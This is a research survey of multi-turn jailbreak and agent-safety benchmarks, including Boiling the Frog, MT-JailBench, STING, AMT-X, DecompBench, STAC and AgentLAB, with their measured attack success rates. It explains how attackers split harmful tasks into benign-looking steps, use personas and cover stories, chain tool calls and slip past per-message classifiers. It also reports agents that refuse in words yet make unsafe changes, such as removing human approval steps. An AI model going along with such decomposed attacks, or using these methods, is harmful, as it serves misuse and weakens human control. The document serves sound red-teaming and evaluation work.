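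The sequences written by human experts are evidence that ToolShield has learned more than the format of the benchmark. The experts wrote them without the categories, and ToolShield still reduced the sequences' success rate from 93% to 18%. This check was needed because ToolShield generates multi-turn test cases of its own, and some of its rules closely match the benchmark's structure. Under one rule, the agent should refuse requests that assemble a script from parts over several turns when the combination reveals malicious intent.

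### Harmless turns before an open request

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) also uses fixed sequences, but it surrounds the harmful request with ordinary work instead of disguising or dividing it. In the warehouse, the robot would first list what is in each bay, correct a label and sweep an aisle. The tester would then mention that a lorry is due at noon and everyone is in a hurry. Next, the tester would plainly ask the robot to put the red crate in the locked room, and then perhaps ask for an updated stock list.

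The benchmark has 157 such chains, most between 4 and 20 turns long. 135 chains contain at least one risky request, and the other 22 contain only harmless ones, as a control. The agent works in an office setting, where it can list, read and write files. A risky request might be to falsify a training record or switch off a monitoring rule.

These chains have no single-prompt originals, so they are not strictly transformations. Bisconti and colleagues start from a list of risks, drawn partly from the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. For each chain, they choose a risk and an office setting, create the files, plan the order of the turns, and define what state of the files would count as unsafe. They explain the purpose of each kind of turn but don't say whether people or a model wrote the wording. They also describe no step for checking that models refuse the risky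 request when it is sent alone.

A judge scores the attack using the relevant file as it was before and after the risky turn, and ignores the agent's reply. The attack succeeds only if the file has reached the unsafe state, so it succeeds when the agent refuses in words but makes the change anyway, and fails when the agent agrees but changes nothing.

Across nine models, the attack success rate was 44.4%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest rate, 92.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 20.5%. The judge could not decide in about 20% of cases, which were all counted as failed attacks, so these figures are conservative. Counting those cases as successes would raise the overall rate to 64% and change the order of the safest models. Claude Haiku 4.5 would rise to 43%, while GPT-5.3 Codex, which had few undecided cases, would rise from 23% to 31%. Each model ran each chain once, so small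 differences between models may be due to chance.

The harmless turns are useful for scoring as well as for providing context. When Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 Codex in different agent software, its attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8%. The share of harmless requests on which it changed a file also fell, from 91.9% to 6.4%. The agent had mostly stopped editing files, so its low attack success rate was almost no evidence about its judgement.

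The benchmark is named after the story that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly, and the hypothesis is that agents also accept gradually what they would reject at once. The evidence is suggestive. Chains that open with the risky request had a lower success rate than most of those that build up to it, and the rate was highest when the request came between the third and tenth turns. However, the early and late groups contain different chains with different requests, and the late requests may have been easier to accept. A stricter test would move the same request from the first turn to the fifth and change nothing else.

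The most successful chains raise a similar doubt. When the request would weaken human control over an AI system, for example by removing an approval step before a model's release, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time, and no model's rate was below 70%. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that the high rate partly reflects a limitation of their scenarios, which are close to ordinary office editing. An employee may be entitled to ask for a change to the company's approval rules. Without the result for the same request on its own, a reader cannot tell whether the earlier turns made the agent less cautious or whether it never had a reason to refuse.

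## Letting an attacker model write the turns as it goes

In an adaptive test, a second model receives one harmful task and plays the user, reading each response before choosing its next message. It can therefore change its plan as a human tester would. If the warehouse robot replies that bay four is empty, the model can ask where the crate has gone, while a fixed script would still order the robot to move everything from bay four.

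Letting an attacker model write the turns as it goes makes the attack more capable but the results harder to compare. Two tested models no longer receive the same messages, and the attacker may need three attempts on one and thirty on the other. A high success rate can result from weak safeguards in the tested model, a capable attacker, many attempts, or a judge that too readily counts attacks as successful.

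### The parts of an adaptive attack

To separate these influences, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt five published attacks from five kinds of interchangeable module.

| Module | What it does | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Sets the general approach before the conversation starts | Pose as a clerk doing a stock count |
| Generation | Writes the next message | Ask which crates are still in bay four |
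| Evaluation | Scores the response against the harmful task | Check how close the red crate is to the locked room |
| Refinement | Rewords a message that failed | Ask for the same move in different words |
| Flow control | Decides whether to go on, retry, restart or stop | Give up on the stock count and start again |

The modules run in a loop. On turn t, the attack computes

qₜ ~ G(π, x, Hₜ₋₁, e₁…eₜ₋₁)
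rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)
eₜ = E(rₜ, x)
aₜ = C(Hₜ, eₜ).

The generator G writes a message qₜ based on the strategy π, the harmful task x, the conversation history H, and the earlier scores. The tested model M sends a response rₜ, the evaluator E scores it, and the flow controller C chooses the next action aₜ. The sign ~ means the generator samples its message at random, so two runs of the same attack can differ.

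An attacker can plan in advance and still adapt. With offline generation, the attacker drafts the whole sequence of messages before sending any, and can then adapt only by rewording a message or going back to an earlier turn. With online generation, it writes each message after receiving the target's latest response. Chain of Attack, Foot-In-The-Door and ActorBreaker generate offline. Crescendo generates online, as does X-Teaming, in which several models plan and carry out the attack together.

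Zhang, Wei and colleagues then started from Crescendo and swapped in the other attacks' modules one at a time. Replacing the generator lowered the success rate substantially, while replacing refinement or flow control made less difference. The online generators did best, as expected if reading the responses helps, but the generators also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would run the same generator online and offline.

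The attacker does not seem to need a large stock of strategies either. In another experiment, Crescendo's generator used the same strategy on every run and relied on random sampling for variety, while X-Teaming's generator received a new strategy each time. Crescendo's success rate was high within the first few runs and X-Teaming's rose more gradually, but the two ended at about the same level. Some of the benefit of a long search may come from making more attempts.

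### How budget and judge change the ranking

The main comparison used 159 HarmBench tasks and four tested models. Each attack first ran with its inventors' settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the tested model. Every attack then ran under the same tighter limits of ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts.

The researchers also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which an attempt succeeded only if three judges agreed. Two of these judges, adapted from Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door, give a yes or no. The other scores harmfulness on a five-point scale. The table shows the success rates on GPT-5 in percent.

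| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

X-Teaming's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8% with the smaller budget, probably because it could no longer restart with a new strategy after a failure. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate fell little, but it depended heavily on which judge scored the conversations. On GPT-4o, the method's own judge counted 86.8% of the tasks (about 138) as successes, while all three judges, scoring the same conversations, agreed on success for only 17.6% (about 28).

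On GPT-5, Foot-In-The-Door ranks second and Crescendo last under the original conditions, but they swap places when both controls are applied. Ranking the attacks by their inventors' own figures would therefore get the order badly wrong. Under the controlled conditions, Crescendo was the best attack on the other three models, although it had done worse than guessing on GPT-5 in BSD's multiple-choice test.

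Which attack is stronger depends on how many attempts the attacker in the threat model can make, so no single ranking can replace the old one. With the original budgets and three judges, X-Teaming beats Crescendo on all four models, but with the small budget, Crescendo leads on three of them.

Requiring all three judges to agree can also miss genuine successes. If each judge independently recognised 90% of them, all three would agree on only about 73%. An attack guided by a lenient judge may also stop as soon as that judge scores it as a success, when a few more turns might have led the others to do the same. The three-judge figures correct for generous scoring but may overcorrect, and comparing a sample with human labels would show by how much.

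Small differences in success rate deserve little weight. Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3% when its budget shrank. A smaller budget should not make an attack stronger, so the five-point rise is probably due to chance. X-Teaming's lead over Crescendo on GPT-5 in the last column is also small, at about 11 tasks out of 159.

### Working through a task in phases

These attacks target chat models. *Helpful to a Fault* (ICML 2026) introduced STING, which tests agents by turning AgentHarm's single-prompt tasks into adaptive conversations.

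In STING, a strategist model invents a harmless-looking persona and divides the task into phases. An attacker model then works through the phases in conversation with the agent. One judge checks each response for a refusal, and another checks whether the agent has completed the current phase. In the warehouse, the persona might be an auditor and the phases might be finding the crate, opening the room and moving the crate. The attacker would keep trying to get the room opened until the second judge decided that it was open. If a strategy fails, STING tries another, up to a set limit.

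The table shows average AgentHarm scores as percentages, including partial credit. The columns for STING and X-Teaming show how many strategies each could try.

| Model | Single prompt | STING, 5 strategies | STING, 10 strategies | X-Teaming, 5 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |
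| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |

With ten strategies, STING roughly doubled the score for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score for Gemini 3 Flash rose by 5 points, which is within the uncertainty of about 6 points on each of the two scores. STING's score for a task is the best over all the strategies it tried, whereas the single prompt gets only one attempt. Repeating the single prompt ten times and keeping the best result would show how much of the gain comes from the extra attempts.

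X-Teaming, one of the two best attacks in the controlled chat comparison, did worse here than simply stating the task. It is designed to obtain text, and a persuasive conversation does not by itself get an agent to call the right tools in the right order. Results from chat tests are therefore a poor guide to which attacks will work on agents.

*Helpful to a Fault* also proposes reporting a discovery curve instead of one final success rate. For each number s, the curve gives the share of tasks on which at least one of the first s strategies succeeded. Suppose a robot carries out four of ten forbidden tasks under the first strategy, two more under the third, and none of the other four under any strategy. The curve is at 40% for one or two strategies and 60% from three onwards. A second robot that reached 60% only at the tenth strategy would have the same final rate but be much harder to break.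 Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery summarises the curve in one number, which is higher when attacks succeed on more tasks and after fewer strategies.

Human annotators agreed closely with STING's judges. The refusal judge was right in 98% of the cases it labeled refusals, and it caught 93% of all refusals. For the phase-completion judge, those figures were 99% and 94%. STING's success rate and the AgentHarm score can still move in opposite directions. When the attacker had the names of the agent's tools, GPT-5.1's AgentHarm score rose from 31.4% to 36.7%, while STING's success rate fell from 49.8% to 38.6%. An agent can sometimes satisfy the phase judge by answering from its own knowledge without calling a tool, which earns little credit on AgentHarm. It can also make the expected calls but get results that do not achieve the phase's aim.

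The experiments covered seven languages. Attacks in languages with less training data were not consistently more successful, unlike in earlier findings on chatbots. A classifier that screened user messages one at a time and blocked those it flagged as malicious lowered Qwen3-Next's harmful score in English by only 3.8% of its original value. This may be because no single message in a well-divided plan needs to look malicious. A safety instruction in the agent's prompt lowered the harmful score by 38.9%, but also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 5.7%.

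### Do the later phases matter?

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) also divides an attack into phases, but uses the same five for every harmful task: learning what the target model can do, finding where it refuses, questioning the refusal, recasting the request as legitimate work, and asking for the complete answer. The attacker follows written rules for moving between phases. It advances when a checklist is mostly satisfied or the phase's turns run out, and jumps to the last phase if the target has already revealed enough.

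Shen and colleagues tested six models on seven harmful tasks, 42 combinations in all. Judges checked each conversation against three critical criteria: whether the answer was complete, contained real values, and gave enough detail to act on. A lenient success met at least one criterion, and a strict success met all three. Over three identical runs, the lenient rate was between 97.6% and 100% and the strict rate was between 66.7% and 78.6%, so as many as a third of the attacks succeeded only under the lenient rule.

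The researchers then stopped the attacker at earlier phases to see how much each phase contributed. The table also lists the number of turns that the phase budgets normally allow up to each stopping point.

| Last phase allowed | Turns | Lenient success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding where the model refuses | 4 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Questioning the refusal | 7 | 35.7% | 26.2% |
| Recasting the request | 9 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
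| Asking for the complete answer | 12 | 97.6% | 78.6% |

The large jump comes when the attacker is allowed to recast the request. However, each cap removes turns as well as phases, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a phase's content from the effect of additional attempts. Giving the attacker nine turns but only the first three phases would help separate them. The caps are also imperfect, since an early disclosure still sends the attack to its final scoring.

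The last phase may add nothing to the strict rate. The 78.6% in the bottom row is from the best of the three full runs, which average 71.4%, the same as the run without the last phase. With 42 combinations and one run per cap, only the jump between the second and third rows is large enough to rely on. Shen and colleagues did not rerun earlier attacks under their own judges, so the near-perfect lenient rate is not evidence that AMT-X is stronger than Crescendo or X-Teaming.

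The choice of attacker model can also distort results. Shen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because developers can switch off its content filters. If the attacker model refuses to write a message, the attack fails and the tested model looks more resistant than it is. Their attacker also received the judges' scores during the conversation. A real attacker would not normally get these from the provider, but could run a judge privately.

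### Freezing the conversations for reuse

An adaptive attack is expensive to repeat for every new model, and its results vary from run to run. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, run the attacks once and keep the best results as a fixed benchmark. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Existing attacks turn 200 HarmBench tasks into a large pool of prompts, using four small open models as targets. The researchers call these the development models.
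2. A selection rule favours prompts that succeed against as many of the development models as possible. One version of the rule first takes the best prompt for each task, so that no task drops out.
3. The 500 selected prompts become the benchmark, and every later model receives the same ones.

The multi-turn version draws on four conversational attacks. Prompts chosen at random from its pool succeeded 46.0% of the time on ten models that were not used to build the benchmark, and choosing them with the version of the rule that covers every task raised this to 78.1%. The increase shows that prompts that break several small models tend to break others too. Because the rule mostly leaves out the failures, 78.1% does not estimate how often the underlying attacks work. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models than to estimating risk.

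Freezing a conversation creates a further problem, because half of it consists of a model's responses. MT-AgentRisk freezes only the user's messages and lets each tested model write its own replies. The multi-turn version of Jailbreak Distillation also freezes the earlier replies, which come from a development model, so the tested model writes only the next one. By the definition of a turn used here, it takes part in only one turn. The tested model might have refused an earlier request that the development model accepted, but the test can't detect this.

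Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues checked whether the borrowed responses bias the results. They took conversations that the Speak Easy attack had produced with each development model and replayed them to the other three. The conversations were not notably more successful on the model that had written the responses. This is reassuring for those four models, but they are all small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the check covered only one of the four attacks. A larger model that refuses early might give responses much less like those in the history it receives.

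Replay can still be a realistic test of some attacks, because someone using a model through its API can often supply the earlier conversation, including replies the model never gave. Users of ordinary chat websites usually cannot do this. For an agent, the transcript would also have to match the state of its environment, because describing an action in the transcript does not carry it out.

### The tests developers run on their own models

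Developers also run tests with simulated users, which are easier to repeat than tests with people. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company builds its multi-turn misuse tests. Policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages. Criteria specific to each area of risk then determine whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. Because the criteria differ, Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas.

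The score is the share of conversations that the model handled appropriately, so a higher score is better, unlike with an attack success rate. A single lapse fails the whole conversation. In a new set of tests on influence operations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each, partial help counts as harmful even if the model stops before completing the request. This rule is closer to AMT-X's lenient rule than to its strict one.

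In child safety tests, Claude Fable 5.1's multi-turn results differed with the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. It handled 84% of the conversations appropriately without a system prompt, with a margin of 6 points either way, and 100% with the one used on the claude.ai website. The 84% was measured without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. The model also gave harmless responses to 99.9% of harmful single-turn requests without a system prompt. The gap between that figure and the 84% does not measure the effect of adding turns, because the two tests use different requests and scoring rules.

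Experts who read the conversations noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A single-turn test could not have revealed the second pattern. But the card does not make clear how often Claude Opus 4.6 softened or declined a message it was supposed to write. Frequent softening would make the conversations milder than the experts intended.

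Scores from different cards are also hard to compare because the tests change. The influence-operations tests replaced an earlier set, and Anthropic revised its tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5.

OpenAI takes many of its test conversations from real use instead. The Production Benchmarks in its card for GPT-5.6 represent difficult examples, chosen because existing models did not yet handle them well. The main score, "not_unsafe", is the share of cases in which the model produced nothing that the relevant policy forbids. OpenAI warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary traffic. If the conversations keep an older model's replies, the same question applies to them as to the frozen conversations in Jailbreak Distillation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also lists mental-health tests with simulated adversarial users.

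Some developers' tests allow much longer searches than the research benchmarks. For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses an attacker model without safety training. The attacker can call the tested model up to 400 times, is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another route. An automatic check determines whether the attack has succeeded. In this test, Claude Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Claude Fable 5. Based on offline tests and internal and external red-teaming, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories".

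Human testers still found that Claude Fable 5.1 did not reliably block tasks divided in a certain way. Trajectory Labs, a company hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours on cybersecurity tasks and sent more than 6,500 requests. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never told the model the overall aim. Six of the sessions produced no working result. The other four produced one, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve comparable results unaided, which would make the misuse uplift close to zero. Confirming this would require a run with the weaker model alone.

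## Designing tasks that divide into ordinary steps

A test builder can write new harmful tasks that need several steps instead of rewriting single-turn ones. This is slower than transforming existing tasks, which Li and colleagues did for MT-AgentRisk as a systematic way to scale up safety testing. Kothamasu and colleagues wrote new tasks for DecompBench, released in June 2026 and revised in October, because they doubted that existing tasks would divide well.

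### Why a borrowed task may not divide

The order to put the red crate in the locked room is hard to divide into ordinary steps. A tester could split it into "pick up the red crate" and "carry what you are holding into the locked room", but a robot that remembers the first message can tell that the second refers to the red crate. Further splitting would not help much, because the order contains only one action that matters. The tester could give the crate a new name, but the test would then measure whether the robot recognizes the crate by that name. Adding other chores would make the conversation look contrived, since someone who only wanted the crate moved would have no reason to ask for them.

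MT-AgentRisk fits this argument. Only about 12% of its sequences are a plain series of steps, perhaps because few of the borrowed tasks had natural stages. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 divided the tasks, and a different decomposer might have chosen differently.

However, human experts split some of the same tasks with a high success rate, so borrowed tasks can be divided in ways that work. But that rate does not show that each piece looked harmless by itself.

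Designing tasks to be divisible narrows what the test can measure. Suppose a warehouse robot is forbidden from doing 100 jobs, of which 90 are single actions and ten have natural stages. A test built from those ten will show how the robot handles divided jobs, but not whether most forbidden jobs can be divided. Similarly, a high success rate on DecompBench is weak evidence of what share of all harmful tasks an attacker could split up.

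### Four criteria for a designed task

Kothamasu and colleagues set four criteria for their tasks:

- **Inherent maliciousness.** The whole task is plainly harmful, so a safety-trained model should refuse the single-prompt version.
- **Inherent decomposability.** The task needs several operations that depend on one another, which gives it natural places to divide.
- **Benign subtask isolation.** Each subtask looks ordinary to someone who has not seen the others.
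- **Execution difficulty.** A weak model cannot complete the task alone, even if it never refuses.

The first and third criteria are hard to meet together, because the goal must be alarming when stated in full but reachable through steps that seem harmless. The third also depends on who divides the task, since a clumsy decomposer can put the harmful aim into one of the subtasks. Kothamasu and colleagues therefore check the subtasks separately, with guard models and a human annotator.

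To test the first criterion, Kothamasu and colleagues ran the same three models on the single-prompt versions of their own tasks and of two earlier collections. The OpenAgentSafety runs included only the 99 tasks in which the main user has a malicious aim. The table gives the refusal rates in percent.

| Model | OpenAgentSafety | MT-AgentRisk | DecompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 24.2 | 46.0 | 88.3 |
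| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.3 | 54.5 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 11.1 | 20.3 | 23.9 |

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused far more of the DecompBench tasks, so dividing the tasks could reduce their refusals much more. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, refused few tasks in any of the three collections. Whether a task meets the criterion in practice therefore depends on the model being tested.

The high refusal rates on DecompBench may reflect how its tasks are worded rather than more harmful goals. Kothamasu and colleagues describe their tasks as more explicitly harmful than those in OpenAgentSafety, and a blunt description is easier to refuse than a vague one. An attacker writing a single message would probably avoid such blunt wording. Rewriting the DecompBench tasks in the style of the older collections, with the same goals, would show how much of the difference in refusal rates comes from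 the wording.

### Drawing a task as a graph

DecompBench represents each attack as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a step in the attack, and an arrow from one step to another means that the first supplies data the second needs. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the same step.

Suppose the forbidden warehouse job is to get the red crate into the locked room along with everything else in its bay. The graph has six nodes and three branches that meet at the last step:

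find the crate's bay → load everything in that bay onto a trolley → push the trolley inside

fetch the key → unlock the door → push the trolley inside

clear the doorway → push the trolley inside

The arrows fix only part of the order. The robot has to find the bay before it loads the trolley and fetch the key before it unlocks the door, but it can clear the doorway at any time before the end. The first five steps can come in 5!/(2 × 2) = 30 orders. A decomposer can choose any of these orders, and can also combine neighbouring steps in one message.

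The job is possible only if the graph is acyclic. If the key were inside the locked room, the robot would need the key to open the door and would have to open the door to get the key, so no order of steps would work.

A graph also makes it easy to see whether a task's steps are connected. If the robot could skip sweeping the floor without affecting any other step, sweeping would have no arrow leading out of it, and a builder would know it was padding.

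### From 335 capabilities to 253 tasks

Kothamasu and colleagues begin with a list of 335 capabilities, operations that the test environment supports. They describe each one neutrally and record its input and output types. In the warehouse, looking up a crate would take the crate's name and return a bay number, while unlocking a door would take a key. The types prevent nonsensical connections, such as using a key where the robot needs a bay number.

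Each capability also has one to three role tags, which determine the nodes it can fill. The most common roles are discovery, such as listing the files in a directory (91 capabilities), and data access, such as reading from a database (88). The 28 capabilities tagged "exfiltration", the security term for taking data out of a system without permission, include ordinary operations such as sending an email and posting in a chat, which may be part of a theft in one graph but not in another.

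The next component is a set of 101 seed tasks, which people wrote by hand as graphs. The graphs capture the writers' judgement about how an attack fits together, and their nodes are abstract enough for different capabilities to fill them. For example, "fetch the key" could become "ask the office for the key" or "print a new key card", as long as the result opens the door.

Even a short graph can be filled in many ways. One with a discovery node, a data-access node and an exfiltration node could be filled in 91 × 88 × 28 = 224,224 ways if every type matched. The types rule out many of these combinations, but some of the rest would make no sense as an attack or would repeat an earlier task with small changes. Kothamasu and colleagues therefore filter the results for realism and diversity.

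For the realism filter, Claude Haiku 4.5 separately scores each candidate from 1 to 5 on how feasible the goal is and how realistic the scenario is. If either score is below 3, the program discards the candidate and samples another. Both scores are a model's estimates, so they are weaker evidence than a completed run or a comparison with recorded attacks.

GPT-4o then writes the task text, using information about the files, accounts and services in the environment. The text describes the outcome the attacker wants but not the steps to reach it. In the warehouse example, the text would contain an instruction to have the red crate in the locked room by noon, without mentioning a key or trolley. This keeps the single-prompt version from giving the agent a ready-made plan. It also means the seed graph does not determine how the task is finally divided, and Kothamasu and colleagues note that the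 number of subtasks depends on the decomposer.

GPT-4o also writes the checkpoints, which are yes-or-no conditions that a successful attack must meet. For the warehouse job they might be:

- The red crate is in the locked room.
- The door is locked again.
- The stock list contains a believable explanation for the empty bay.

Fixed rules can check the first two by inspecting the warehouse afterwards. The third needs a model as judge, because no simple rule can determine whether an explanation is believable. DecompBench uses both kinds of check, and counts an attack as successful only if every checkpoint passes. This standard is strict, since an agent that passed each of four checkpoints 90% of the time, independently, would complete only 66% of its tasks.

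The revised benchmark has 253 tasks in eight categories of harm, or about 2.5 tasks for each seed. Tasks from the same seed share a structure, so an agent that fails one may well fail the others for the same reason. If the tasks were independent, an attack success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. If tasks from the same seed always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be closer to 10 points. The real margin should lie between the two.

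### Are the tasks hard enough?

To test the fourth criterion, Kothamasu and colleagues used an abliterated version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Abliteration is a technique that removes the internal signal associated with refusing. They gave the model the single-prompt version of every task. It refused none and completed none, and it passed about 6% of the checkpoints. They concluded that removing a model's safety training is not enough for it to complete the tasks.

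That conclusion holds for Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama is a weak baseline. Qwen3-Coder, which anyone can also download, completed 15.7% of the single-prompt tasks with its refusals in place. An attacker can therefore complete at least that share without the strong model, and a calculation of misuse uplift that used Llama's zero would overstate the strong model's contribution. Qwen3-Coder also failed about 60% of the tasks without refusing them, so most of the benchmark was still too hard for it when stated in one message.

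The control doesn't show why Llama failed. An agent has to operate real services through software designed for capable models, and a small model may fail at this even when the task is harmless. Testing Llama on harmless tasks that use the same services, like those AgentHarm pairs with its harmful tasks, would show whether this caused the failure.

The single-prompt version may also be the wrong comparison, because an attacker with a decomposer could send the subtasks to the weak model instead of the strong one. The weak model would then not have to plan the whole attack, which may be the hardest part for it. If it completed 20% of the divided tasks, that 20% would be the proper baseline for measuring what a strong model adds.

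The checkpoint figures also need careful interpretation. In the revised results, Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4% of the single-prompt tasks and completed none, yet it passed 13.7% of the checkpoints. Unless the 3.6% of tasks it did not refuse had unusually many checkpoints, most of those passes must have come from tasks it refused. It may have done some preparatory work before refusing, or some checkpoints may pass without any harmful act. Running an agent that does nothing would show how much of Llama's 6% was a real step towards harm.

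A task that nobody could complete would also pass the difficulty control. Brown and colleagues guarded against this by requiring strong models without safeguards to agree on an answer. DecompBench relies on the feasibility score before a task enters the benchmark, and afterward on whether agents complete the divided version. An agent's success proves that the task is possible, but a task that every agent fails could be hard or broken.

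### STAC builds tasks from chains of tool calls

*STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) automated the design work and checked feasibility by running each attack. Each harmful task is a chain of two to six tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. Every call except the last should be harmless alone, and the last does harm because of what the earlier ones have set up.

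In the warehouse, the first call might put the red crate on a blue pallet and the second might store the blue pallet in the locked room. Storing a blue pallet is normally a routine job. The process has four stages:

1. A generator model receives a description of the environment, its tools and one of ten ways in which agents fail. It plans the chain without trying it.
2. A verifier model makes each call in the environment and compares the result with the plan. If the pallet turns out to be too wide for the door, the verifier can replace it with a trolley and try again.
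3. A third model works backwards from the verified calls and writes user messages that would naturally lead to each of them, except the last.
4. A planner model talks to the tested agent and tries to obtain the last call, with up to three messages.

The verifier is this method's main advantage over asking a model whether a chain is feasible, because it confirms that each finished chain has worked at least once. Li, He and colleagues produced 483 cases this way, using four complex environments from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for sabotage by agents, and 62 simpler environments from another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench.

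However, the tested agent takes part only in the fourth stage. The earlier calls do change the environment, but the agent receives them as a conversation in which it appears to have made them. This solves the mismatch between transcript and environment that affects frozen conversations, but the test cannot detect an agent that would have stopped at an earlier step. In DecompBench, by contrast, the tested agent carries out every subtask itself.

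STAC's standard for harm is also looser. None of its four stages tests whether a model would refuse the goal if a user stated it plainly. The example that Li, He and colleagues publish ends with the loss of an important document, which its owner may be entitled to delete. An agent that complies has been careless, but has not necessarily done something its safety training should have prevented.

### How often the chains succeed

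Seven of the eight models that Li, He and colleagues tested made the final call in 91% to 95% of cases within three messages. The eighth, Magistral Small, did so in 77.8%. It refused only 2.3% of the time, so its lower rate probably reflects limited ability. Refusals were rare for every model, averaging 1.2% by the third message.

The researchers also compared STAC with two other attacks, using the 390 cases from the SHADE-Arena environments. One sent a single message with the same final goal, and the other was a version of X-Teaming adapted for agents.

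| Attack | Success rate | Refusal rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 72.8% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| X-Teaming | 61.5% | Not reported | 4.2 |
| STAC | 95.1% | 0.5% | 2.8 |

STAC's 22-point lead over the single message cannot come from avoiding refusals, because both had a refusal rate of 0.5%. In almost all the single message's failures, the agent neither refused nor reached the goal. STAC's earlier calls may have set up conditions the goal required, such as the pallet with the crate on it. STAC also had up to three attempts at the last call. On the full set of cases, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 87.4% after one attempt to 93.4% after three, so the extra attempts probably explain some of the lead.

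The single message's low refusal rate may result from its wording. STAC's planner wrote it, and the judge rated only 1% of these messages as looking harmful. STAC therefore compares two disguised attacks, whereas DecompBench's single-prompt version states the harm openly, so the two benchmarks' gains from division measure different things. The comparison with X-Teaming is also uneven, because the agent could act only once after each of X-Teaming's messages but up to ten times after each of STAC's.

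A defence that made the agent weigh harms against benefits before each tool call lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6% and raised the refusal rate from 1.9% to 29.8%. By the third attempt, the success rate had risen to 86.7%, about 7 points below the third-attempt rate without the defence. The agent could sometimes recognise a chain's purpose, but it did not hold to that judgement when the attacker reworded the request.

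GPT-4.1 was the generator, verifier, planner and judge as well as one of the tested models. This overlap matters less than it would in a chat test, because success means making a specific tool call, which is easier to recognise than a harmful answer. A rule-based search of the logs for that call could confirm the judge's decisions.

### The same attack on newer models

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method and tested it on later models. Its attacker guides the agent through the whole chain and rewrites its messages when progress stalls. The paper also confirmed that GPT-5.1, acting as a monitor, consistently refused the malicious tasks, a check that comes closer to DecompBench's first criterion. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for tool chaining and for what the paper calls intent hijacking, in which the attacker uses personas and cover stories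 to persuade the agent to do the whole task.

| Model | Tool chaining | Intent hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.1 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3 | 27.2 |

The three newer models resisted persuasion better than GPT-4o did, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was clearly better at resisting tool chains. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two attacks on Claude to safeguards that detect a malicious request but not a series of harmless calls. That explanation is plausible, although tool chaining could run for 20 turns and intent hijacking for only seven. Against Qwen-3, successful tool chains took 8.5 turns on average, so a seven-turn limit would have cut many of them short.

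A classifier that screened for adversarial prompts lowered the success rate of tool chaining on GPT-5.1 from 94.6% to 48.6%, but lowered the rate for intent hijacking only from 59.8% to 55.4%. The larger drop for tool chaining is surprising if its messages look more innocent than persuasion does. Some of those messages were evidently less ordinary than they were meant to be, at least by this classifier's standard.

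### What hand-made tasks cost

Writing tasks by hand is slow. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* that building 300 tasks for agents that operate a computer screen took two months and more than 1,000 hours of expert work, or over three hours per task including review. Unlike in DecompBench, the user's instruction in these tasks is harmless, and the danger lies in the environment or in the result of carrying out the instruction. As a rough guide, though, 253 fully hand-made tasks would take more than 840 hours at the same rate, and 101 seeds would take about 340.

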